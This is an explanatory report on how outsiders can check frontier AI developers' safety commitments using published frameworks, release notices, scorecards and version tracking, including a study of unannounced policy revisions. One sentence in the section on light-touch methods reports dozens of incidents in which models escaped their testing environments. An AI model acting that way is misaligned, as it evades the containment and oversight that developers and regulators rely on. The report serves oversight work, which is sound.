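# Verifying compliance with AI safeguards through unintrusive monitoring: published policies, release notices and third-party access

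## What unintrusive monitoring is and which promises it can test

Unintrusive monitoring of AI safeguards means checking AI developers' safety promises using public documents, notices that developers must issue, and whatever access they agree to give. Monitors have no right to enter buildings, inspect servers or demand private records. The promises come mostly from frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models. The promises concern severe dangers, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out large cyberattacks or escaping its developer's control.

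A frontier developer usually sets out these promises in a safety framework, sometimes called a scaling policy. This published policy covers how the company tests its models for severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a stated danger level, or threshold. Each statement that binds the developer to a practice counts as a commitment, whether its wording is "must" or only "may".

### What developers promise, and how the promises arose

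Most frameworks rely on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments," in which the developer promises to apply certain safeguards if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability. In a typical example from OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology once it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat, and OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

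That example comes from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve developers' frameworks by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models. Eleven promise to secure their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's controls. Only nine state conditions for calling off a deployment, eight state conditions for halting development, and seven commit to tests that draw out a model's full abilities. A checker therefore needs a separate list of promises for each company.

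METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September. Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of every public version of these documents, dates OpenAI's first policy to December 2023 and Google DeepMind's to 17 May 2024.

Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. In the text archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The companies also promised to be publicly transparent about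 how they do this, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. Four more companies, Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI, had signed by 7 February 2025, a few days before the French summit (MLex, 2025).

Twelve of the twenty signatories have published a framework. They are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and seven of them published their first version in February 2025, the deadline month. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of which signatories have published frameworks, names six that have not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM summarised its existing governance practices instead, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency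 Preparedness in China* (2025) treats all eight as having failed to honour the pledge, though a lenient reader might give Samsung partial credit. Zhu still counted twelve frameworks in September 2026. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from an advocacy group, recorded no published framework at Zhipu, now Z.ai, and urged Mistral to publish one.

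Anyone with a web browser could have made that count. It needed no cooperation from the companies, and it caught eight of them short.

Law has since made the practice more binding. California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously ..." a framework. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to write a framework, implement it and give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the EU's regulator for such models.

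Neither duty covers every developer. Most of SB 53 applies only to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have annual revenue of $500 million, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). Most of its provisions took effect on 1 January 2026. Signing the European code is voluntary, and a company may show by other means that it complies with the AI Act. EU officials can check things that journalists cannot, because signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks, and only when publication helps to reduce risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

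### Who checks, and from what evidence

Monitoring starts with published policies, because they establish what the developer must do. Release notices provide further evidence. In a release notice, a developer tells the public or an authority that it is about to release a model or has just done so, and includes the required information. That information is often in a system card (or model card), the developer's report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. SB 53 requires transparency reports from developers that train models above its computing threshold, even if they fall below its revenue threshold. Signatories of the European code send the AI Office a report on each model that could pose systemic risk before releasing it.

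The sources described so far all give the developer's own account. Access for outside assessors is the only source that can provide inside evidence against that account. Assessors are people or bodies outside the company who test its models or review its conduct. With black-box access, they can send a model inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets them examine its internal workings. Assessors may instead carry out a compliance review, which checks whether the developer follows its own framework. Signatories to the European code undertake to give independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, in many cases including versions with minimal safeguards.

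Regulators are the obvious users of this monitoring, and their number is growing. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. Watchdog groups work from the public material. The Future of Life Institute grades nine companies on 37 indicators, and the Midas Project, another nonprofit, logs changes to AI companies' policy documents, including unannounced ones. Researchers do similar work more systematically. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on an earlier set of pledges. Customers can use the results too. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends using the institute's grades as a benchmark of how suppliers govern themselves, rather than as a ranking of products.

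Rival companies also have an interest in monitoring one another. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when danger approaches, and some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Companies that make such conditional pledges have to know how their competitors behave.

Foreign governments get access to the evidence mostly through agreements. In June 2026, South Korea's AI safety institute signed a memorandum with OpenAI on a framework for evaluating AI security, the fourth such partnership after those with the United States, Britain and Japan, as IANS reported in *S. Korea Forges AI Security Alliance with OpenAI* (2026).

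More intrusive methods exist, at least as proposals. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* lists ten, including inspectors whom a government must agree to admit and controls that depend on agreements about advanced hardware. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) sketches a scheme that uses special-purpose verification devices in data centres. Developers have reason to prefer document checks, which require no new equipment and leave trade secrets and model weights with the company. A state that admits foreign inspectors risks exposing military or commercial work, and a state legislating at home may fear driving away an industry it wants to keep. California seems to have had this second concern. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a broader safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and convened experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) weighed innovation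 against risk and recommended a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53 followed, and a legislative analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes it as "very light-touch". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues add that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state lets them design their own practices and keeps the power to verify.

The preference for light methods is not settled. Six companies signed a White House plan built around independent audits and internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, 30 September 2026), and several developers then agreed to ten principles drafted by a British foundation (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, 4 December 2026). Those pledges are voluntary, but California is moving towards compulsory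 rules. In November 2026, after dozens of incidents in which models escaped their testing environments, the state recommended that government set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and have the authority to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Companies can still refuse these measures unless lawmakers act on the proposals.

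### Keeping a promise and making a good one

Compliance is whether a developer follows its framework, and adequacy is whether the framework would keep people safe if the developer followed it. A developer can fully comply with a weak framework or violate a strong one. The Seoul text distinguishes the two, calling on companies to explain what part outsiders play in assessing "the adequacy of their safety framework" and their adherence to it. The European code likewise has signatories review both.

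Much outside scoring of AI companies' safety frameworks assesses whether they are adequate. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) rated twelve frameworks against 65 criteria of good risk management and gave low scores. They also found the commitments so vague that a reader has trouble determining whether a company has kept them. Vague wording can therefore make a compliance check impossible. OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" is a mild example, because two honest people could look at the same safeguards and disagree about whether the company had met its own condition.

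xAI has supplied a sharper one. In its framework of December 2025 the company set a condition for deploying a system: a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model lies. As a safety standard this is lax. As a testable promise it is excellent, because anybody who can query the model can run the benchmark, or something close to it, and compare the result with one half. In the version of June 2026, as Zhu documents, xAI replaced the number with a qualitative judgement about whether each risk is acceptable, incorporating a margin of security. The new standard may well be stricter in practice. An outsider has lost the means of telling.

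### What would look different if the developer broke the promise

The xAI case suggests asking of any commitment what an outsider would observe differently if the developer broke it. If nothing would look different, careful reading cannot test the promise, however firmly the developer worded it.

Where there is a difference, its size matters. Suppose a checker begins 80% confident that a developer tested a new model before releasing it. Suppose too that a system card describing such tests would appear in 95% of cases where the tests took place on time, and in 60% of cases where they did not, since a company can describe late or thin testing in much the same language. (These figures are invented.) Finding the card then raises the checker's confidence only modestly:

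0.80 × 0.95 / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60) ≈ 86%

Finding no card has a much larger effect:

0.80 × 0.05 / (0.80 × 0.05 + 0.20 × 0.40) ≈ 33%

Likewise, when a developer can easily produce a reassuring document, its absence is strong evidence of a breach, but its presence is weak evidence of compliance.

Five promises of the kind that developers commonly make fare very differently under the question:

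| Promise | What an outsider would observe if the developer broke it | Visible to |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a report with each new model | The model is available and no report exists | The public |
| Test for severe risks before release | Missing or late test results, which a published summary can hide | An assessor with access |
| Apply a safeguard above a threshold | Test results above the threshold, and a model that still answers requests the safeguard should block | An assessor with access |
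| Protect model weights from theft | Usually nothing, unless a thief releases the weights or an insider speaks | Neither |
| Limit the model's use inside the company | Usually nothing, unless an insider speaks or an incident spills outside | Neither |

The public can partly check safeguards, since any customer can send a released model a dangerous request and see whether it refuses. But the commitment takes effect only once the model has passed the threshold, and the evidence for that usually comes from the developer's own tests, sometimes on versions of the model that are never released. Without those test results, a member of the public who finds a missing safeguard cannot show that the developer has breached its commitment.

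Even generous access to a model does little to show whether its weights have been stolen. White-box access lets an assessor study how the model works, but that doesn't reveal who has copied it. The absence of a known leak also proves little, since a competent thief has no reason to reveal the theft. If a developer opened its security records to a compliance reviewer, the entry in the table would change for that reviewer, to the extent that the records were complete.

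When a company uses its own model before or without releasing it publicly, which is called internal deployment, outsiders depend on what the company chooses to tell them. The Future of Life Institute included three questions about internal deployment in the survey for its 2026 index, and five of the nine companies returned the survey. It also urged OpenAI to evaluate the risks of internal use before giving its staff broad access to a model. Customers could not tell from the product or its release date whether OpenAI had followed that advice.

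## Turning a published policy into a list of testable promises

A safety framework contains many promises, and a checker must ask separately of each one what an outsider would observe if the developer broke it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, uses the words "we will" dozens of times. The checker therefore starts by turning the document into a list, with one commitment per line and enough detail that two people working independently would run the same test.

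### Saving the version in force

The checker compares each action with the version of the policy in force on the day the developer acted. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026. If it released a model on 1 June, version 3.3 would apply, even if the checker found version 3.4 on the website in August.

The checker saves the policy file and records its version number, effective date and download date. These are easy to mix up. For example, Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026, but the policy there was still version 3.4, in effect since July.

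Next comes a file hash, a short string that a standard function such as SHA-256 computes from the file's contents. Changing a single comma produces a different string, so anyone who later receives the saved copy can recompute the hash and see whether somebody has altered it. (Re-exporting a PDF without touching its words usually changes the hash too, so it is worth hashing the plain text separately.)

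To prove where a file came from and when, the checker needs a copy held by a third party, because a hash proves neither. Google DeepMind's web page *The Frontier Safety Framework* gives a date for each version. AGORA, an outside archive, lists the same date for the first version in its entry *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* and marks the document as defunct.

### Writing one line for each commitment

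The checker then reads the whole document, including footnotes and appendices, and copies out every commitment. Some sentences need two entries. For example, Anthropic writes that if it substantiates a staff report that it broke its policy, and the matter involves a material safety risk, "we will promptly notify the Board and we may ...". The checker lists the duty to notify the board separately from the option to notify the public, because merging them might later lead the checker to accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise it never made to inform the public.

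For each line the checker records:

- who must act
- what triggers the duty
- what the developer must do
- by when
- what exceptions apply
- what evidence would show that the developer had done it

A field left empty on this form is already a finding. For example, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to early June 2026, found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a decision about deployment, so the form would list a trigger for xAI's thresholds but no action.

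METR sorts the contents of frameworks under nine headings, including thresholds, security of model weights, conditions for halting development, and the timing of tests. The headings are useful for checking that a list of promises is complete. METR's extracts from the frameworks are less useful now because they come from Anthropic's version 2.2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.0, which the companies have since replaced.

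Some statements that look like promises do not belong on the list. Anthropic's policy has a long table with one column for the company's own plans and another for what the whole industry should do. The plans only summarise commitments from elsewhere in the policy and its related documents, so listing them would count those commitments twice. The industry column does not belong either, because Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following it unilaterally.

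Each promise on the list also needs a rating for how firmly it commits the developer. "Must" and "will" rank highest. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) often uses the present tense instead ("we conduct"). A checker can reasonably treat these sentences as firm, even though they read like descriptions, because the company presents them as its protocols. "Aim", "strive" and "work toward" rank lower because a developer breaks such a promise only by not trying, which outsiders can rarely prove. "May" ranks lowest, since no conduct could break it. Qualifiers such as "as appropriate" weaken even a firm verb.

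The last mark shows whether the public, an assessor with access, or nobody outside the company could run the test. Two duties in the same part of Anthropic's policy get different marks. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report, its overall account of the dangers its models pose, every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is dated August, so the next is due between November 2026 and the end of February 2027, and the public can check whether it appears on time. Anthropic also promises a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed in public. An assessor might find the date of that determination in internal records, but the public can't see it, and if Anthropic never makes the determination, the analysis never falls due.

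A weak commitment can still be easy to test. Anthropic describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments", yet some of them are very easy to track. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a goal set on 19 February 2026 with a target date of 1 January 2027. Anthropic would build an internal method for finding jailbreaks, meaning ways around a model's safeguards, that did at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. Success would be judged by a report comparing the two sets of findings. The company recorded the goal as complete on 6 October. An outsider can check those dates, but Anthropic made the comparison itself.

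### Working through a clause from Google DeepMind

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework, published on 17 April 2026, has a clause that looks easy to test, though a footnote adds an exception. The company conducts a "critical capability assessment" of a new frontier model "prior to the first external deployment". The assessment examines how close the model is to the company's danger thresholds, for instance in helping with cyberattacks.

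| Field | Entry | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Google DeepMind, with an "appropriate governance function" ruling on exceptions | Which body that is |
| Trigger | First external deployment of a new frontier model | When a release is a new model and when it is a version of an old one |
| Action | A critical capability assessment, centred on "early warning evaluations" | How much testing is enough |
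| Deadline | Before that deployment | Whether a preview for testers starts the clock |
| Exceptions | Low-risk deployments, such as to "a small number of trusted testers", if the governance function accepts the remaining risk | How many testers are few, and what else is low-risk |
| Evidence | A dated assessment, and a dated approval for any exception | Whether outsiders will see either |
| Strength | Firm, with a discretionary exception | How far the exception reaches |
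| Visible to | An assessor with access to internal records | How much a public model report would reveal |

For later versions of a model, Google DeepMind requires a fresh assessment only if the version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and the company also believes that the change could undermine its case for accepting the risks. Because of this trigger, the same software could fall under a firm duty or a conditional one, depending on whether the company treats it as a new model or a later version.

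The exception for approved previews with a small number of testers is harder to check. In a hypothetical case, Google DeepMind gives a new model to 40 outside testers on 1 March, finishes the assessment on 20 March and opens the model to the public on 1 April. If 40 is a small number and the right body approved the preview, the company kept its promise by finishing the assessment 12 days before the public release. Otherwise, it finished 19 days late. The public might see only the April date. An assessor who could read the approval could confirm that it existed, but would still have to decide whether 40 is a small number.

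The literal wording also leaves a gap, because the duty applies only to the *first* external deployment. If an exempt preview comes first, this clause, read strictly, does not require an assessment before the public launch. Google DeepMind surely does not intend that, and a fair checker would read "first" as "first that is not exempt". The checker should write that interpretation down, though, since the company did not supply it.

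The framework also does not name the body that approves exceptions. The Future of Life Institute similarly reported that it was unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives. The checker can easily ask the company and record the answer or the lack of one.

### Three ways to score the list

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways for a reviewer to make a framework measurable.

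The simplest method is for the reviewer to grade each commitment as written, perhaps as compliant, partly compliant or noncompliant. This takes little work, and readers can match every grade to a sentence in the framework. But it doesn't resolve the framework's ambiguities, including the one about the preview in March.

A company can instead translate its framework into controls, which are specific policies, processes or technical measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. The company, or a firm it hires, states an outcome and then lists the controls that should produce it. In a mock example from Homewood and colleagues, the outcome is that a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) stays accurate after the model's release. Five controls support this outcome, including monitoring of the case by two named staff members, a quarterly review of the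 threats and a meeting after every release. The reviewer then tests a random set of controls.

For the Google DeepMind clause, suitable controls might be a launch system that blocks outside access until a dated assessment is on file, a register of testers, and a named official who signs each exemption. Staff find controls easier to follow than vague prose, and a failed control shows what needs fixing. Companies can also borrow methods from finance and technology, where such reviews are common. But controls can be expensive to design, and rigid ones can slow a company's response to new dangers.

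The remaining option is to score how well established and consistent a company's processes are, known as their maturity. Homewood and colleagues use a five-level scale from "reactive" to "optimized", with level three as a common target. They apply it to a promise to forecast when models will reach danger thresholds. A company at level one does little or no forecasting, while a company at level three has fully described its forecasting process, follows it consistently and uses the results in management decisions. Maturity scoring suits promises that no single event can fulfil, and it encourages steady improvement. However, it takes substantial resources, reviewers rarely use it to check compliance, and it can favour continual refinement over one-time fixes.

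Controls seem the best fit for the Google DeepMind clause because an assessment either came before the launch or did not, and even a company with a mature process can launch before doing one. Homewood and colleagues also suggest controls for anything more ambitious than a minimal review, for which they suggest the unaltered text. None of their suggested packages includes maturity scoring.

Since the company usually writes the controls, it can leave out an awkward commitment and still pass the review. The checker can catch such omissions by going back to their original list, because every line on it should lead to at least one control. People without inside access cannot watch controls operate, but they can write yes-or-no questions and try to answer them from public documents.

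### Sixteen companies and their White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turns published commitments into a list of testable promises. Fifteen companies made eight promises to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The promises covered adversarial testing, information sharing, security of model weights, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, labelling of AI-made content, public reporting, research on societal risks, and work on society's greatest challenges.

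The researchers divided these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, and wrote criteria for meeting them. A company scored 1 if its own published documents showed that it met the indicator, and 0 otherwise. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. For example, to earn the point for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to identify such a team publicly and document that it had adequate resources or authority.

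Sixteen companies and 30 indicators made 480 judgements. Two researchers scored every one separately and agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. That agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Two people handing out points at random, at the study's final rate of 53%, would agree about half the time:

0.533² + 0.467² ≈ 50%

The researchers' level of agreement was therefore roughly halfway between chance and perfect. They named ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreements, even though they had chosen the indicators to be decidable.

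The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 76.7%. Apple scored lowest, at 13.3%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so the researchers suspect that the promises fitted the first group's business better.

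Security of model weights had the worst result, an average of 17%. It had three indicators: cybersecurity practices, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. Eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft met two indicators each, which leaves Amazon and Google with one each:

(3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3) / 16 ≈ 17%

(One passage in the paper gives 22.9%, but that is impossible with eleven zeros and no full marks.)

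A zero here can mean that a company published nothing, and not that it broke its promise. Only the promise on public reporting obliged companies to publish anything, and a company has a decent reason to keep quiet about how it guards its weights. Some of the sixteen largely do not develop models at all. Suppose that 70% of companies with sound security publish no evidence of it, and that 90% of companies with poor security publish none either. (Again, these figures are invented.) A checker who began with even odds that a company's security was sound would, after seeing a zero, still put the chance at 44%:

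0.50 × 0.70 / (0.50 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.90) ≈ 44%

Secrecy does not excuse everything, however. At least one company publicly met each of the three indicators, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

High scores also need careful interpretation. Companies averaged 92.2% on labelling AI-made content, but half of them made no audio or visual models and met the indicators by default. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9%. Every company also earned a point for joining an information-sharing forum because all belonged to a consortium run by the US government, whether or not they shared anything about risks there.

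The researchers recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show completion, and that companies report on their actions, for example six months after signing. A checker would then have to guess much less when filling in the evidence field. The study appeared in 2025, but its scores are based on what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

### What newer scorecards add

The Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index is more current, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. It also covers xAI, Mistral and three Chinese developers, none of which signed the White House promises. The institute supplements public documents with its company survey, which includes questions about whistleblower protection and outside testing. The survey helps with non-disclosure because a company that leaves a question blank has at least had the chance to answer it.

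Seven experts grade each company in six areas, and the institute averages their grades. Anthropic received a C+ overall, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Since the previous edition, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh.

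These grades are weak evidence of whether a company keeps its own promises. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, only four of the 37 indicators concern safety frameworks, compared with ten for information sharing and nine for current harms. Grades in the frameworks category ranged from B- for Anthropic to F for two companies.

Stelling and colleagues rated the frameworks themselves. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve would score 54% on their scale, three times the median. That score is close to the White House average only by coincidence, because the White House average measures documented conduct rather than written promises.

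The White House study is older than the index but easier to audit. It includes all 480 scores with their reasons and sources, so anyone who doubts one of OpenAI's 25 points can look up the evidence. For the index, the institute's experts choose their own weights and their individual grades stay confidential, so outsiders can't recompute OpenAI's C grade.

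## Tracking changes to the policy

A list of commitments covers only the version of the policy it came from. In December 2023, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases. When it revised its framework in April 2025, it kept only a clause that leaves third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. OpenAI published a list of twelve changes with that revision but, as Zhu documents, omitted this one. A checker who works only from the 2025 text will not have government access on their list, so they will not flag it if OpenAI ends that access.

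A checker who has only the current text can't detect changes that a developer doesn't announce. A weakened promise, for example, looks like the one the company always made. To catch the change, the checker has to keep every version, compare each with the one before, decide which differences matter, and read what the developer told the public about the revision.

### Finding the changes that matter

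Keeping every version is hard because developers sometimes replace a file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine such replacements, most of them trivial. But within two months of publishing version 1.1 of its framework in February 2025, Meta cut the words "match or" from its statement of which models the framework covers, so models that only equal the best existing ones were no longer covered. Both files are labelled 1.1. A saved hash is enough to detect that a file has changed, but finding the change requires a saved copy.

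Software can do much of the monitoring. Open Terms Archive's public collection *GenAI EU* has checked 56 sets of terms from 12 AI services for changes twice a day since November 2025. It is meant for studying how providers regulate the use of their products, but the same method would work for safety frameworks.

The checker also needs related documents, since a commitment removed from the framework may appear in one of them. When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2026, it dropped its plans for security audits, and a separate compliance document now contains a shorter promise of security testing and independent review. Anthropic has also withdrawn three earlier versions of the compliance document from the website that hosts it, so readers can see the changelog for those versions but can't compare it with the texts.

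To compare two versions of a policy, the checker takes each commitment in the older version and looks for the passage on the same subject in the newer one. The developer may have kept, strengthened, weakened or removed the commitment, or moved it elsewhere. The checker then searches the newer version for commitments that were not in the older one.

Many changes affect only the wording. A change is material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firmly it binds, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a given result. Under Zhu's rules for coding changes, which cover the common doubtful cases, replacing "will" with "aim to" weakens a commitment. Removing an item from a list that begins with "including" is material because the list defined the scope, but removing one from a list of examples is not. A change that strengthens a commitment in one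 respect and weakens it in another counts as a weakening.

The checker then asks whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would have learned of the change. Meta announced its change, writing in its 2026 changelog that its measure for high-risk models had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence" of its framework. It had moved from discussing improvements every six months to doing so at least every twelve, but a reader of the changelog could not tell whether the interval had grown or shrunk. Zhu counts this as partly announced. OpenAI did not announce that it had dropped its promise on government access.

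A developer may describe changes to its policy in several places. Anthropic describes them in the policy's changelog, on its policy page, in blog posts and in its August 2026 Risk Report, which has a section on changes since the previous report. The checker should read all of these before concluding that a change was unannounced.

### The silent revision rate

Zhu turned this procedure into a measurement. Of the twelve developers with frameworks, only seven had issued more than one labelled version. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions and calculated two rates for each pair that came with an account from the developer:

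strict rate = (silent + partly announced changes) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes / all material changes

The gap between the two rates is the share of changes that the developer partly announced.

Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to version 3.0, in February 2026, was the largest revision in the study, with 86 material changes. Anthropic announced 28 of them, partly announced 31 and left 27 silent:

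strict rate = (27 + 31) / 86 = 58 / 86 ≈ 0.67

lenient rate = 27 / 86 ≈ 0.31

Anthropic made the most important change openly, explaining at length why it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments". It had previously implied that it would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a comparison published by the research group GovAI, point out that the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was reaching the same danger level without equivalent ones. The new version drops the pause and turns protection against theft by the most capable states into a recommendation for the whole industry. It leaves the safeguards already in place unchanged.

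Zhu credits Anthropic generously for that explanation. Version 2.2 included a promise to delete model weights in some circumstances. Anthropic did not mention deletion in its post, but Zhu counts the removal of this promise as announced because the company had said it was loosening commitments of that kind.

Other changes were harder to find. Version 2.2 required a comprehensive assessment when a model showed a fourfold rise in "effective compute" (a measure of the resources behind its training) or when six months of later improvements had accumulated. Anthropic announced its new schedule of Risk Reports but did not mention that it had removed the fourfold trigger or dropped a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Williams and Freund noticed that Anthropic had also removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from the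 policy, without explaining why in the new text.

In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic promises to record the differences from the previous text in its changelog. The two-sentence entry for 3.0 calls the update a comprehensive rewrite and links to the blog post. A lenient checker might accept the link as a record of the differences, but a strict one would not, because the post leaves out many of them. Anthropic did better with version 3.4 in July 2026, when its changelog numbered five changes and gave reasons for most of them.

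The eight revisions that came with an account compare as follows:

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
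| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

Long explanations did little to reduce the share of changes that went unmentioned. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was the longest, at more than 14,000 words, while Google DeepMind's account of version 3.1 was 358 words long and had the lowest strict rate of unmentioned changes. Developers that listed more separate items tended to leave a smaller share of changes unmentioned, though eight revisions are too few to be confident about that.

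The rates also depend on whether one counts by commitment or by section. If a developer rewrites five commitments in one section and mentions the section once, a reader may feel adequately warned. Counting by section, Zhu gets a strict rate of 49% and a lenient rate of 20%.

### Which changes go unannounced

Developers weakened, removed or relocated a commitment in 230 of the 306 material changes that Zhu could trace back to an earlier commitment, or 75%. That figure leaves out 173 commitments that were new. Counting every new commitment as a strengthening would give a much milder result:

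230 / (306 + 173) ≈ 48%

Existing promises clearly tended to loosen, but neither figure shows whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because losing one promise to pause may matter more than gaining ten promises to hold meetings.

Developers also announced weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. Under the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and the share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions. Under the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%, so developers left out both kinds of change entirely at about the same rate. The gap under the strict measure comes mainly from vague announcements, which named the area that had changed but not how it had changed. For example, Google DeepMind used to define one threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates. It replaced this with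 acceleration from "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

xAI does not appear in the table because it published no account of any of its four revisions, which together made 88 material changes. In the one from February to August 2025, it replaced a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. A silent revision rate needs an account to compare with the text, so xAI has no rate at all, and a league table built on these rates would leave out the least communicative company. Treating all 88 changes as silent would raise the pooled strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%:

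(252 + 88) / (392 + 88) ≈ 71%

(118 + 88) / (392 + 88) ≈ 43%

The coding method limits confidence in these numbers. Zhu was the only human coder. A system built on Anthropic's Claude models made the first pass, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and spot-checked the rest. Later checks also used Claude models, and Anthropic is one of the companies under study. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether a change was announced or only partly announced. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two of them scored about 0.6 against Zhu on the choice between announced, partly announced and silent, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

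The strict rate still held up fairly well. It was 52% and 55% in the two models' coding of a sample of changes, compared with 58% in Zhu's. The lenient rate was less stable. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases and moved many of them from silent to partly announced. "More than half of material changes are not clearly announced" is therefore a safer summary than the percentage for either rate.

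The study also can't show why a change went unannounced. A company might deliberately hide a change that weakens its policy, or the people who write the changelog may describe only the parts they worked on or the new features they are proud of. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, and a checker who finds an unannounced change shouldn't either.

### Why developers revise

Developers have good reasons to change their policies. Thresholds written in 2023 were guesses about models that did not yet exist, and some were poor. Anthropic, for example, used to require a round of tests every three months. It later found that this made its teams run tests often instead of improving them, so in October 2024 it extended the interval to six months. At the same time, it disclosed that it had finished its latest round three days late under the old rule. A checker who applied the new rule to that round would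 have missed the breach.

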